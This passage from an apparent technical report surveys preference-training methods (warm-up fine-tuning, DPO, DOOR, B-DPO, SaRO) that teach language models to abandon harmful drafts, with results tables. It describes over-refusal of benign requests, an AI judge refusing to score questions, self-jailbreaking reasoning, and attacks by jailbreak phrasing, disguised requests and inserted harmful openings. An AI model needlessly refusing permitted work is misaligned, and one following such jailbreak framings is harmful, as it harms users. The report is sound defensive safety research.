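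A model should never reset on an ordinary request, such as one for a bread recipe. This seems easy to achieve. Zhang and colleagues report that their models almost never reset in tests unrelated to safety, even though the general data they mixed in was ordinary preference data, not counter-pairs. Sel and colleagues also add general examples, so that their model does not learn to correct every answer. Adding a few counter-pairs on ordinary requests would be an easy precaution, but thousands more would teach little to a model that already handles these requests well.

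**Harmless requests that sound dangerous** probably deserve the most effort. A correct answer to the programmer's question contains words such as "kill" and "terminate", and a correct answer to the shopkeeper's describes how people steal. If the harmful drafts in the training data are about crime and the safe ones are about bread, the model can do well by resetting whenever crime comes up, and it would then reset during its safe answer to the shopkeeper.

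A model may mistake a harmless request for a harmful one because of its wording as well as its topic. *Don't Command, Cultivate* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2024) tested OpenAI's o1-preview on harmless requests written in the style of jailbreaks. One asked for a poetic description of a train malfunction that causes passengers brief discomfort but no lasting harm. It also said this was for "intellectual curiosity and safety research", the kind of claim people make in real jailbreaks, and the model blocked it. Training on safe drafts for such requests would teach the model that suspicious phrasing alone is no reason to refuse.

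The draft for a harmless request must be a helpful answer. If a developer uses a model to write the safe responses and that model refuses to explain how to kill a Python process, the counter-pair will reward the model being trained for finishing the refusal. A safety classifier will not catch this mistake. A model that has begun to refuse a harmless request should change course, and some reinforcement learning methods train it to do so.

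It also helps to use the same response opening with different requests. "Sure, here is how" should lead to an ordinary answer to a programmer's question and a reset when someone wants to plan a burglary. With both cases in the data, the model cannot rely on the opening alone to decide whether to reset.

### How much general data to include

Zhang and colleagues aimed for 90% general data and 10% safety data. They used 12,260 general pairs from OpenAssistant-2, a public collection of conversations with human rankings, and the 1,367 safety pairs from HH-RLHF. For the general pairs, they kept the English conversations and took the two highest-ranked responses to each prompt.

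In a preliminary experiment, an even split made the model substantially less helpful and brought no meaningful gain in safety. The paper gives no figures for this experiment, so the result is a reason to avoid too much safety data but doesn't show that 90:10 is the best mixture.

The trial may also have reduced the amount of general data, not just its proportion. With 1,367 safety pairs, an even split allows only 1,367 general ones, unless the safety pairs are repeated or filtered less strictly. If Zhang and colleagues reached 50:50 by dropping general pairs, they removed almost nine tenths of the model's general training data, which alone could explain why it became less helpful. A developer can test the proportion without this problem by keeping the amount of general data fixed and varying only the safety data.

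### Balancing harmful and benign requests

Using equal numbers of harmful and benign requests does not guarantee balanced behaviour. Wang and colleagues sampled 16 responses to each prompt from a version of Llama3-8B that they had already fine-tuned to reason about safety before answering. They kept at most one pair per prompt. The chosen response helped with benign prompts and refused harmful ones, and the rejected response did the opposite. Many prompts produced no pair because all 16 responses helped or all 16 refused. After balancing the harmful and benign groups, they had 738 pairs.

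The test set contained 210 harmful and 210 benign requests, all phrased like jailbreaks, and GPT-4 judged the model's responses. After DPO, the share of harmful requests the model handled safely rose from 90.5% to 95.2%, but the share of benign requests it answered rather than refused fell from 90.5% to 86.6%. That is about ten fewer unsafe answers and eight more needless refusals. The average of the two scores rose only from 90.5% to 91.0%.

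In 2025, the same group had models write their own safety guidelines. The model received a few harmful and benign prompts, compared them, and wrote instructions for telling them apart and answering each kind. It also wrote more prompts in the same style and labelled them as harmful or benign. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on answers it had written when given the guidelines, so that it would later follow them without being given them. Finally, they used DPO with pairs that favoured refusing harmful prompts and helping with benign ones.

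The experiments used two reasoning models, R1-Qwen-7B and R1-Llama-8B, and three sets of disguised requests. WildJailbreak hides requests in stories and role play, MathPrompt presents them as mathematics, and in MaliciousEducator the user claims to be teaching professionals. In one of the benign prompts in the last set, a supposed computer science teacher asks how to terminate a C program. The table gives results for the original model, the model after supervised fine-tuning, and the model after DPO.

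| Test and model | Harmful requests handled safely (%) | Benign requests not over-refused (%) |
|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak, R1-Qwen-7B | 42.4 → 73.8 → 76.7 | 94.3 → 85.7 → 92.4 |
| WildJailbreak, R1-Llama-8B | 54.3 → 89.0 → 90.0 | 99.0 → 83.8 → 86.5 |
| MathPrompt, R1-Qwen-7B | 62.7 → 76.7 → 88.0 | 100 → 83.3 → 84.7 |
| MathPrompt, R1-Llama-8B | 69.6 → 77.7 → 92.7 | 100 → 83.8 → 92.7 |
| MaliciousEducator, R1-Qwen-7B | 11.1 → 71.1 → 80.0 | 100 → 97.7 → 100 |
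| MaliciousEducator, R1-Llama-8B | 17.8 → 82.2 → 82.2 | 100 → 97.8 → 100 |

Supervised fine-tuning made the models much safer but also made them refuse more benign requests. DPO then reduced over-refusal in all six cases without reducing safety in any. In the group's earlier experiment, DPO had increased over-refusal. One possible reason for the difference is that the later models had more needless refusals for DPO to correct. Before DPO, the earlier model already answered 90.5% of benign requests, while most of the later ones had dropped to about 85% or lower on WildJailbreak and MathPrompt.

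The researchers also kept the number of DPO pairs fixed and varied the ratio of harmful to benign prompts. More benign prompts generally reduced both over-refusal and safety. For R1-Llama-8B on WildJailbreak, safety fell from 91.4% to 87.6%, while the share of benign requests the model did not refuse rose from 84.3% to 88.6%. Ratios of 3:5 or 5:3 typically had a higher average score than an even split. But in the WildJailbreak case the average was about 88% at both ends of the range, so changing the ratio mostly exchanged one kind of error for the other.

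The variety of the prompts may matter as much as the ratio. Models trained on WildJailbreak answered every benign request in MathPrompt, which models trained on MathPrompt itself did not. R1-Llama-8B answered only 81.0% of the benign requests in WildJailbreak when trained on MathPrompt, compared with 86.5% when trained on WildJailbreak. A narrow set of benign examples may teach a model to recognise one style of harmless request but still refuse some others.

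Both experiments measure over-refusal rather than over-reflection (how often a model breaks off a safe draft), so the ratios are only a rough guide for training a model to revise.

A developer also has to choose how many pairs should reward a reset and how many should penalise one. Zhang and colleagues do not report how many of each they used. Equal numbers are a sensible start, partly because a large imbalance could teach the model to prefer long or short answers, much as the models in *Olmo 3* did. In pairs that reward a reset, the chosen response contains a discarded draft and tends to be longer than the rejected one, while in pairs that penalise a reset it tends to be shorter. The developer can then vary the split while holding the general data and the total number of safety pairs fixed, and count resets separately on harmful drafts, safe refusals and harmless requests that sound dangerous.

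## Running the training: warm-up, then direct preference optimisation

Once the preference pairs are ready, training runs in two stages. The model first learns to produce a trigger through a warm-up round of supervised fine-tuning. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) then teaches it when to produce one.

### The warm-up loss

Zhang and colleagues start from the base versions of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, which have learned to continue text but not to hold conversations. The chat versions have already had heavy safety training, which would make it hard to tell what the new method contributes. The warm-up minimises this loss:

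L(θ) = −E[log p_θ([RESET] + y⁺ | x + prefix(y⁻))] − E[log p_θ(y⁺ | x)]

Here θ is the model's adjustable parameters, x is the prompt, and E is an average over the training examples. The expression p_θ(a | b) is the probability the model gives text a after text b. The first term falls as the model becomes more likely to reset and answer safely after a harmful opening, and the second falls as it becomes more likely to answer safely from the start. Zhang and colleagues also mix in general conversations to keep the model helpful.

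The harmful prefix appears only to the right of the bar, so the model reads it but is never rewarded for predicting it. In the cocaine example, the loss includes "[RESET] I cannot help you smuggle drugs into a workplace" but not "Maybe try hiding". If the loss included the whole string, the warm-up would also teach the model to suggest hiding places, and longer prefixes would strengthen this effect.

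The developer leaves the prefix in the input but excludes its tokens from the loss. Many training scripts exclude only the user's prompt and count everything in the model's turn, so a developer who reuses one unchanged will train the model on the harmful text.

### Why the warm-up alone is weak

After the warm-up, the models hardly ever reset. The table shows how often they did on Zhang and colleagues' 1,033 harmful prompts, first when the models wrote their own answers and then when the researchers inserted a harmful opening.

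| Share of answers with a reset (%) | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Own draft, after warm-up | 2.4 | 0.2 |
| Own draft, after DPO | 60.6 | 49.9 |
| Inserted opening, after warm-up | 56.7 | 66.7 |
| Inserted opening, after DPO | 92.7 | 98.9 |

The warm-up taught the models to reset in more than half of the answers that someone else had begun for them, but they rarely reset in their own drafts. Gemma still gave unsafe final answers to 9.0% of the prompts and Llama to 4.8%. Even if every reset had turned a harmful draft into a safe answer, Gemma would have corrected only about 20% of its harmful drafts and Llama about 4%.

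Zhang and colleagues do not explain this difference. One likely reason is that the warm-up has far more places where a reset would be wrong than where it would be right. Each harmful opening supplies one reset, while a safe response or a general conversation can supply hundreds of places where a different token is correct. The test also picks the most probable token at every step, so if training raised the probability of a reset from almost nothing to 30%, the number of resets might not change.

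Unlike the warm-up, DPO directly compares resetting with carrying on. It made resets far more common, although many of the new ones probably interrupted safe drafts. Zhang and colleagues call the warm-up crucial but do not report a run of DPO without it, so the warm-up's exact contribution is unknown.

### The DPO loss

For a prompt x with a chosen response y_w and a rejected response y_l, Rafailov and colleagues define the loss as:

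L_DPO(θ) = −E[log σ(β log(π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − β log(π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)))]

- π_θ(y | x) is the probability that the model in training gives to response y. The warm-up loss writes the same quantity as p_θ.
- π_ref(y | x) is the probability that the frozen reference model gives to it.
- σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.
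- β is a positive number that the developer chooses.
- E is the average over all preference pairs, and log is the natural logarithm.

Each log ratio is the change written as Δ in the section on counter-pairs. For a single pair, the loss is therefore −log σ(β(Δ(y_w) − Δ(y_l))). Training software usually reports the quantity inside σ as the "reward margin".

The formula comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback, which looks for a model that earns a high reward r(x, y) without moving far from the reference. β sets the price of moving. The best model for this goal gives each response the probability π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β), divided by a number Z(x) that makes all the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives:

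r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, so it can't be computed in practice. DPO avoids computing it by using only differences in reward. Rafailov and colleagues assume that people prefer y_w to y_l with probability σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), which is the standard Bradley–Terry model of preferences. Both responses answer the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels in the difference, leaving the expression inside the loss.

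At the start of DPO, the model and the reference are identical, so every margin is 0. Each pair then pushes on the model with a strength proportional to σ(−margin), which shrinks as the margin grows:

| Reward margin | Loss | Strength of the push |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.313 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.127 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.02 |

β determines how far the model has to move to reach a given margin. With β = 0.1, a margin of 2 requires the gap between the two changes in log probability to reach 20. With β = 0.025 it requires 80. A smaller β therefore lets the pairs keep pushing for longer and takes the model further from the reference.

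Zhang and colleagues tried values of β from 0.025 to 0.2 and learning rates from 1 × 10⁻⁷ to 2 × 10⁻⁶. They made one pass over the data in batches of 128 pairs, or a little over a hundred updates. They then kept the model that was safest on the test portion of HH-RLHF. That criterion does not penalise needless resets, so it may have favoured settings that made the model reset too often.

Rafailov and colleagues normally use the fine-tuned model as the reference model because the responses in the pairs came from it. If the responses came from elsewhere, they recommend first fine-tuning on the chosen ones, so that the reference model assigns them a reasonably high probability. Zhang and colleagues' responses came from elsewhere, and their warm-up serves much the same purpose, except that it leaves out the harmful prefixes.

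### Why the shared opening cancels

In both of Zhang and colleagues' pairs, the two responses begin with the same text. The derivation below and the numerical example after it apply the DPO loss to those pairs, and both are original to this report.

Suppose both responses begin with text p, after which the chosen one continues with a and the rejected one with b. A model's probability for a text is the product of its probabilities for the successive tokens, so the logarithms add up:

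log π(p + a | x) = log π(p | x) + log π(a | x + p)

This is true of both the model and the reference. Subtracting one from the other gives Δ(p + a) = Δ(p) + Δ(a after p), and the same goes for b. The gap between the two responses is therefore:

Δ(p + a) − Δ(p + b) = Δ(a after p) − Δ(b after p)

Δ(p) cancels regardless of its value, so this holds throughout training. The comparison begins at the first token where the responses differ. In a pair that rewards a reset, that token is [RESET] in the preferred response and the next word of the harmful answer in the other.

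The probability of the shared opening can still change during training, because the same parameters produce all of the model's text.

The cancellation depends on tokenisation and length normalisation. If a cut falls inside a word, the tokeniser may split the shared text differently in the two responses, so the developer should cut between tokens. Some variants of DPO also divide each response's log probability by its length. The same opening then counts for more in the shorter response, so part of Δ(p) remains.

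### A worked example: a falling loss and the same number of resets

For the counter-pair, in which p is the opening of the safe answer and r is the rest of it, the gap is:

Δ(r after p) − Δ([RESET] after p) − Δ(y⁻ after p + [RESET])

Suppose β = 0.1 and the model starts with a 10% chance of resetting after p. Each row below describes a different way for training to widen the gap by 20.

| What training changes | Loss | Chance of a reset after p |
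|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.693 | 10% |
| The log probability of the unsafe text falls by 20 | 0.127 | 10% |
| The same fall is spread evenly over [RESET] and 99 unsafe tokens | 0.127 | 8.2% |
| The log probability of [RESET] alone falls by 20 | 0.127 | About 1 in 5 billion |

In the second row, the margin is 0.1 × 20 = 2 and the loss is −log σ(2), or about 0.127. The loss has fallen by more than four fifths, but the model is as likely to reset as before. The last row, which shows the result the developer wanted, has the same loss.

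The second row is also easy to reach. If the unsafe text has 100 tokens, a total fall of 20 in log-probability makes each token only about 18% less probable. By then, the pair affects training about a quarter as strongly as it did at the start.

The pair that rewards a reset has a similar weakness. The model can satisfy it by making the rest of the harmful answer less probable without making [RESET] more probable. Resets did become much more common in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, so the example shows what the loss allows, not necessarily what happens in a real run.

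### Three failed attempts on Manacá-1B

*Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (Menezes, Cardoso and Porto, 2026) describes a case in which training scores were excellent but the model's behaviour did not change. The researchers were training Manacá-1B, a Brazilian Portuguese model with 1.7 billion parameters, to refuse harmful requests rather than revise harmful answers. In their first attempt, they used pairs from the harmful part of an existing dataset, and the model over-optimised without improving. In their third, they used ready-made preference data, including about 28,400 pairs of harmless and harmful responses, and again the model did not become safer.

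In the second attempt, each pair combined a good refusal with the harmful answer the model itself had given. After 153 updates with β = 0.1, the model ranked almost every training pair correctly, and the average reward margin reached 1.03. But it refused none of 16 new harmful requests, and it complied with all four of the training prompts that the researchers tried.

This can happen because a refusal can become much more probable and still be very unlikely. The refusals contributed 0.85 of the margin, so their log probability had risen by 8.5 on average, which makes a refusal about 5,000 times as probable. But the exact wording of one refusal may start with a probability of one in a trillion trillion, so it would still be extremely unlikely after that increase. Menezes and colleagues add that the margin compares two fixed texts, whereas the model's behaviour when it writes freely depends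 on the first token it picks.

Supervised fine-tuning on refusals worked. The final model refused 97.2% of 218 harmful requests and wrongly refused 9.2% of 184 harmless ones. The training mix also contained helpful answers and general data. As the researchers raised the share of general data from 10% to 50%, over-refusal fell from 32.4% to 5.9%. It rose to 11.8% at 60%, but each figure in this comparison comes from a single training run and 34 prompts, so the rise is two more refusals.

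Zhang and colleagues found the opposite, that fine-tuning changed little and DPO changed a lot. Their models could already reset after a harmful opening when DPO began, so DPO could strengthen an existing behaviour. Manacá seems to have had no comparable tendency to refuse, since its second generation refused only about 1–3% of harmful requests before the fine-tuning on refusals. The two projects differ in too many other ways to be sure that this explains their results, but before starting DPO it is worth checking that the model can produce a reset.

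### When a wider gap makes the model worse

In *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Shi, Land and colleagues (2024) trained models of 7 and 35 billion parameters with DPO and two related methods. At intervals during training, the models answered 433 varied prompts, and a separate scoring model compared their answers with those of other models such as GPT-3.5-Turbo.

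The best answers usually came from models between the extremes, not from those with the most probable chosen responses or the widest gaps. With DPO, very wide gaps were associated with worse answers after about 1,000 updates. Shi and colleagues found that making the chosen responses slightly less probable produced more varied answers, which helped on unfamiliar prompts, but models with more probable chosen responses recalled facts better. These tests measured general quality, so they do not show where the best point lies for revision.

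A common fix is to add −log π_θ(y_w | x) to the DPO loss, which directly rewards the model for making the chosen response more probable. Shi and colleagues found that this term helps control that probability but does not prevent over-optimisation. It also had little effect on answer quality when it barely changed the probability.

In a revision pair that rewards a reset, the chosen response opens with harmful text. This text does not cancel in the extra term, because there is no rejected response to subtract. Unless the developer leaves the harmful prefix out of the term, as in the warm-up, the term will train the model to begin its responses with harmful text.

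### Hausa: fewer false refusals, worse language

In *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages*, Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests in Hausa, a West African language. They machine-translated English safety data and had people correct 3,000 of the examples. They trained one version on the corrected examples alone and another on those plus 7,000 uncorrected ones, both with supervised fine-tuning and then DPO. Google's Gemini judged the answers to 500 harmful and 200 benign prompts. The scores below run from 0 to 1.

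| Model | False refusals | Helpfulness | Language quality of answers to harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.096 | 0.256 | 0.021 |
| Fine-tuned on corrected data | 0.405 | 0.180 | 0.238 |
| The same, then DPO | 0.110 | 0.255 | 0.023 |
| Fine-tuned on all data | 0.245 | 0.260 | 0.350 |
| The same, then DPO | 0.110 | 0.235 | 0.036 |

Lemofouet and colleagues conclude that a model learns to refuse fluently from fine-tuning and learns when to refuse from DPO, though DPO also makes its writing less fluent. They point out that DPO rewards a model for preferring one response to another, not specifically for writing good Hausa.

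The table also fits a simpler explanation, that DPO mostly returned the model to its original state. Both DPO models score close to the original on every measure, and their sample answers are similar to its answers. When a user asks in Hausa what "dahu" is, the original model and both DPO models answer in Chinese, while the two fine-tuned models answer in Hausa. DPO may have undone the fine-tuning, but a technical fault would produce the same results, for example if the researchers had accidentally tested the DPO changes without the fine-tuned ones underneath. Either way, the drop in false refusals is weak evidence that DPO taught the model to judge requests better, because the original model made even fewer.

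The uncorrected data probably gave DPO almost no signal for distinguishing safe responses from unsafe ones. According to Lemofouet and colleagues, each of its pairs consists of two safe responses that differ in quality.

### DOOR: training the safe response directly

Zhao and colleagues, who criticised DPO for ceasing to reinforce the safe response once the gap is wide enough, replace the single comparison with two separate goals. They call the method dual-objective optimisation for refusal, or DOOR. In the notation used here, its loss is:

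L_DOOR = E[−log π_θ(y⁺ | x + first tokens of y⁻) − (2/β) log σ(−βΔ(y⁻))]

The first term trains the model to refuse after a harmful prefix of random length. It is the first term of Zhang and colleagues' warm-up loss without the reset token, and it continues to have an effect however wide the gap becomes. The second term makes the harmful response less probable than it was in the reference model, and its effect weakens as that probability falls.

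A weighted version, W-DOOR, gives more weight to the tokens that matter most for turning back from a harmful answer, such as "cannot". It identifies them as the tokens to which a DPO-trained model assigns a much higher probability than the reference model does.

The table shows how often attacks that insert a harmful opening succeeded, and what share of XSTest's safe but dangerous-sounding prompts each model refused. The fine-tuned models in the second row were also trained on harmful prefixes.

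| Method | Llama-3-8B: attacks succeeding (%) | Llama-3-8B: XSTest refusals (%) | Gemma-2-2B: attacks succeeding (%) | Gemma-2-2B: XSTest refusals (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 54.7 | 40.9 | 34.6 | 42.2 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 7.1 | 39.6 | 1.0 | 40.0 |
| DPO | 21.0 | 45.6 | 6.0 | 43.8 |
| DOOR | 5.5 | 40.7 | 0.9 | 40.7 |
| W-DOOR | 3.4 | 44.0 | 0.5 | 44.0 |

Fine-tuning alone does almost as well as DOOR, so most of the improvement comes from directly training the model to refuse after a harmful prefix. However, the attacks in this table resemble the training data. When attacks led the model towards harm over several turns, DOOR lowered their success rate only from 52.1% to 48.9% on Llama and from 55.4% to 52.5% on Gemma.

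Zhao and colleagues also found that DPO made the safe text less probable after a harmful prefix than it was in the original model, which supports their criticism. But they trained every method for ten passes at a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁵, whereas Zhang and colleagues trained DPO for a single pass at no more than a fifth of that rate. DPO might have done better with a lower learning rate or fewer passes.

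W-DOOR blocked the most attacks but refused more XSTest prompts than DOOR. Zhao and colleagues suspect that some of the randomly cut prefixes were not yet harmful, so the model learned to switch to a refusal after innocent text. Counter-pairs are meant to prevent this mistake, but DOOR has none and instead uses ordinary fine-tuning on benign examples to protect good answers.

### Balanced DPO: different weights for the two responses

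In *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) keep DPO's comparison of the two responses but change how much each one counts. They suspect that DPO overfits when the model can predict one response from the prompt much more easily than the other. They measure this predictability with mutual information, I(x, y), which is how much seeing the prompt reduces the model's uncertainty about a response.

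To test the idea, they split 20,000 pairs into two halves, one where both responses had similar mutual information and one where the mutual information differed more. Training on the second half produced larger reward margins but less safe models. For Mistral-7B, safety was 1.28 percentage points lower on StrongReject, a set of harmful requests, and 4 points lower on the harmful part of XSTest.

Their method, B-DPO, multiplies Δ(y_w) by one weight and Δ(y_l) by another:

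λ_w = 2I(x, y_l)^α / (I(x, y_w)^α + I(x, y_l)^α)

λ_l = 2I(x, y_w)^α / (I(x, y_w)^α + I(x, y_l)^α)

The response with more mutual information gets the smaller weight, and the two weights add to 2. The researchers set α, which controls how much the weights differ, to 1.5. They also rescale the loss so that each pair has about the same overall effect on training as in ordinary DPO.

B-DPO handled more StrongReject requests safely than DPO on all three models. The share rose from 84.0% to 92.0% for Qwen2-7B, from 70.3% to 73.5% for Mistral-7B and from 78.9% to 85.6% for Vicuna-7B. The researchers did not measure over-refusal, because they used only the harmful prompts from XSTest. A model that had only become more likely to refuse would also score well on their safety tests.

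Unequal weights would cause a problem with revision pairs because the shared opening, p, would no longer cancel, leaving an extra term, β(λ_w − λ_l)Δ(p), in the margin. If the rejected response has twice the mutual information of the chosen one and α = 1.5, the weights are about 1.48 for the chosen response and 0.52 for the rejected one, so the model can increase the margin by making p more probable. In a pair that rewards a reset, p is the harmful opening. In a counter-pair with the opposite imbalance, the model would learn to avoid a good opening.

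Zhao, Wang and colleagues did not train on revision pairs, so nobody has shown that this happens in practice. A developer who wants to try B-DPO on such pairs could apply the weights only after the two responses diverge. If the weights vary by section, such as one for the reasoning and another for the answer, the shared text still cancels as long as it is weighted the same way in both responses.

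### What to monitor during a run

The loss, the margin and the share of pairs ranked correctly can show that training is not working at all. In an early round on Manacá, the margin was still about 0.006 after 24 updates, and the model ranked only 56% of pairs correctly. Good values are much weaker evidence that training is working, so the developer should also track the following.

The developer can record **the probability of [RESET]** at the cut on held-out pairs, separately for harmful and safe prefixes. It should rise after harmful prefixes and fall, or stay near zero, after safe ones. If it rises after both, the model is learning to reset everywhere. If the loss falls while neither probability moves, the model is probably learning from the text after the reset, as in the worked example.

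A useful check after the warm-up is to insert some harmful openings and see whether the model ever resets. During DPO, the model should regularly answer new prompts from scratch, using the sampling settings users will get. These prompts should include harmful requests, ordinary requests and harmless requests that sound dangerous, with resets and refusals counted separately.

These tests need enough prompts. If a model resets in none of 16 safe answers, its true rate could be as high as about 17%. If it resets in none of 300, the limit is about 1%. Menezes and colleagues used 16 harmful and 34 harmless prompts while developing their model, then moved to 218 harmful and 184 harmless prompts because the original sets were too small to distinguish the models they wanted to compare.

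Reading the models' answers can reveal problems that don't show up in the scores. In the Hausa study, all five models, including the original, had a perfect refusal rate on harmful prompts. But when asked how to steal candles from a shop, the original model produced a garbled description of the shop, which the judge could count as safe because it contained nothing harmful. Comparing a few answers from before and after DPO would also show whether DPO has undone the warm-up.

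AI judges can also leave gaps in the results. Menezes and colleagues found that their AI judge refused to score two of the six safety questions in one benchmark, whatever the answer. Their software had been averaging the other four without warning.

**The spread of next-token probabilities.** Shi and colleagues recommend watching the ten most probable tokens at each step. Under DPO, the probability at first spreads more evenly among them. When it starts to concentrate on a few tokens again, answer quality often begins to fall at about the same time. A drop in the total probability of the ten is another warning sign, because the model is then more likely to produce an irrelevant token or switch to another language. Shi and colleagues checked their models every 50 updates, but a run as short as Zhang and colleagues' would need more frequent checks.

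The developer should then choose a checkpoint by its results on both harmful and safe drafts. If the chosen model still resets slightly too often, the operator can make [RESET] less likely without retraining. Zhang and colleagues did this by subtracting a fixed amount from the [RESET] token's score before the model picked each token. Subtracting 5, which divides the odds of a reset by about 150, removed most of the extra delay and left the model about as safe. Subtracting 20 doubled the share of unsafe answers. The adjustment suppresses good and bad resets alike, so it cannot fix a model that has not learned to tell a harmful draft from a safe one.

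## Adapting the pairs to models that reason before they answer

A reasoning model writes out its thinking before it replies, often at much greater length than the answer. For revision training, this reasoning is the first part of the draft. It gives the model more room to identify a harmful request before the answer starts, but the reasoning, the answer or both can be harmful.

A model might work out in its reasoning how to break into a house, then decline to explain. It might also conclude that it should refuse to help a burglar, then help anyway. In *Alignment-Weighted DPO*, Hu, Datla and colleagues (2026) count both as failures because they treat any harmful text in a response as a successful attack. In a model they had trained to reason about safety, these mixed cases made up about 15% of failures. Harmful reasoning before a safe answer may do no damage if nobody sees it, but anyone who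 runs an openly available model can read its reasoning.

A model can also recognise that a request is harmful and then override that judgement as it keeps reasoning. *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (Mao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls this self-jailbreak. *AdvChain* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a snowball effect, where a small error in the reasoning grows into a harmful answer or an excessive refusal. The paper attributes this to training on flawless examples of reasoning, which never show a model how to correct itself.

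Miao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive and Explicit &lt;safe&gt;*, tested whether models can spot such mistakes afterwards. They collected requests that R1-Llama-8B had answered harmfully, showed it each request with its own reasoning, and asked whether the reasoning had properly taken safety into account. The model identified the risk in 82% of cases from AdvBench, a set of openly harmful requests, but in only 45% of cases from WildJailbreak, where the requests are disguised. Because the test used only requests that had led to harmful answers, a model that flagged every case would have scored 100%.

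Over-reflection can also be more wasteful in reasoning models. A needless reset interrupts one answer, but a reasoning model can learn to discuss safety before every answer, even when the user only wants a bread recipe.

### Joining faulty reasoning to a correction

The pair that rewards a reset needs little change to work on reasoning. A developer takes reasoning that leads to a harmful answer, cuts it once the fault is visible, and builds:

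- chosen: faulty reasoning up to the cut + correction + safe answer
- rejected: all of the faulty reasoning + harmful answer

The shared opening cancels in the DPO loss as before, so the comparison starts at the correction. The developer doesn't need a reset token because the correction can begin with an ordinary word such as "Wait", and many products already hide the reasoning from users.

Mou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Twice Makes Large Language Models Safer and More Helpful*, extend this idea to every step of the reasoning. They call their method SaRO. First, they fine-tune the model on reasoning and answers written by GPT-4o, so that it learns to question its own first thoughts. They then build preference pairs in four steps:

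1. They take 580 harmful requests from BeaverTails, a public dataset whose answers people have labelled safe or unsafe, and match a safe answer with an unsafe one for each.
2. GPT-4o writes reasoning that leads to the safe answer. Qwen2.5-72B, in a version without safety training, writes reasoning that leads to the unsafe one.
3. GPT-4o splits the unsafe reasoning into steps and writes a correction to follow each step.
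4. They rank the results, with sound reasoning first, then earlier corrections above later ones, and uncorrected reasoning last.

One of their examples is a user who wants help stealing the country's gold reserve:

| Rank | Reasoning | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Notes that this is a crime and plans a refusal | Safe |
| 2 | Sets out to help the user find information, then corrects itself | Safe |
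| 3 | Sets out to help, plans some research on the gold reserve, then corrects itself | Safe |
| 4 | Sets out to help and plans the research, with no correction | Unsafe |

Ranks 2, 3 and 4 all begin with the same step, so a comparison between any two of them isolates the choice between correcting course and continuing. Comparisons with rank 1 isolate it less well, because rank 1's reasoning comes from GPT-4o while the faulty steps come from Qwen2.5-72B. The model can therefore do well on these pairs partly by learning to prefer GPT-4o's style.

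The example also shares a weakness with C2-Syn. The first "unsafe" step is only a statement that an assistant should help the user find information, which would be a good way to start on most requests. Ranking an immediate correction above continuing could therefore teach the model to question ordinary helpful steps. All 580 requests are harmful, so no stepwise pair includes a case where the same first step is fine. Mou and colleagues also mix in general helpfulness pairs from HH-RLHF, but those pairs are not designed to penalise needless reflection.

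### What the stepwise pairs added

After the warm-up, Mou and colleagues use DPO first on pairs that compare a wholly safe response with a wholly unsafe one, and then on the stepwise pairs. The table shows the percentages of WildJailbreak attacks that succeeded and of XSTest's safe prompts that the model refused.

| Stage | Llama-3-8B: attacks | Llama-3-8B: refusals | Qwen2-7B: attacks | Qwen2-7B: refusals |
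|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60.20 | 25.22 | 24.05 | 5.00 |
| Warm-up | 23.35 | 7.83 | 27.20 | 3.70 |
| Whole-response pairs added | 17.35 | 6.74 | 20.80 | 4.35 |
| Stepwise pairs added | 13.75 | 7.39 | 13.30 | 5.22 |

The stepwise pairs made both models safer and raised their refusal rates by less than one percentage point, which could be chance. Some of the safety gain may come from the extra round of DPO rather than from the content of the pairs. A fairer test would replace the stepwise pairs with more whole-response pairs and keep the amount of training the same.

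Mou and colleagues also compared SaRO with two other methods, starting from models that already had safety training. Qi and colleagues' method trains refusals beyond the first few tokens, and STAIR teaches a model to reason about safety step by step but without explicit self-correction.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B: attacks (%) | Llama-3.1-8B: refusals (%) | Qwen2-7B: attacks (%) | Qwen2-7B: refusals (%) |
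|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 18.30 | 6.31 | 38.35 | 8.97 |
| Qi and colleagues' method | 3.90 | 40.65 | 8.75 | 29.69 |
| STAIR | 1.95 | 23.91 | 4.40 | 28.91 |
| SaRO | 2.98 | 5.95 | 5.82 | 8.10 |

This is the best evidence for SaRO. It blocked nearly as many attacks as STAIR and refused about as few safe prompts as the original models. The attack rate for Llama is uncertain, because another table in the paper gives 4.95% instead of 2.98% for what appears to be the same test and judge. Even at 4.95%, SaRO would have a much better balance than the two alternatives.

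### Reflection on a safe request can be useful

Mou and colleagues give an example in which reflection prevents a needless refusal. A user asks how to bomb an enemy base in *Battlefield 3*, a video game. The reasoning first treats this as a request about real violence but then, after the word "But", identifies the game and explains the tactics. Without this change, the model would probably have refused a safe request.

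The researchers also tested how much single words affect refusals. STAIR refused to explain "the easiest way to sever my employment with a company", but answered when they removed the word "easiest". SaRO answered all six of the published requests. These hand-picked requests are only an illustration, but they are consistent with the large difference in XSTest refusals.

SaRO's models reflected more often than models trained with other methods, both on XSTest and on 500 mathematics problems. Mou and colleagues think this helps explain why SaRO refuses fewer safe requests. They may well be right, but their count does not distinguish reflections that corrected an answer from those that only confirmed what the model was already going to write. A developer worried about over-reflection therefore can't tell whether a high count on safe prompts is good or bad.

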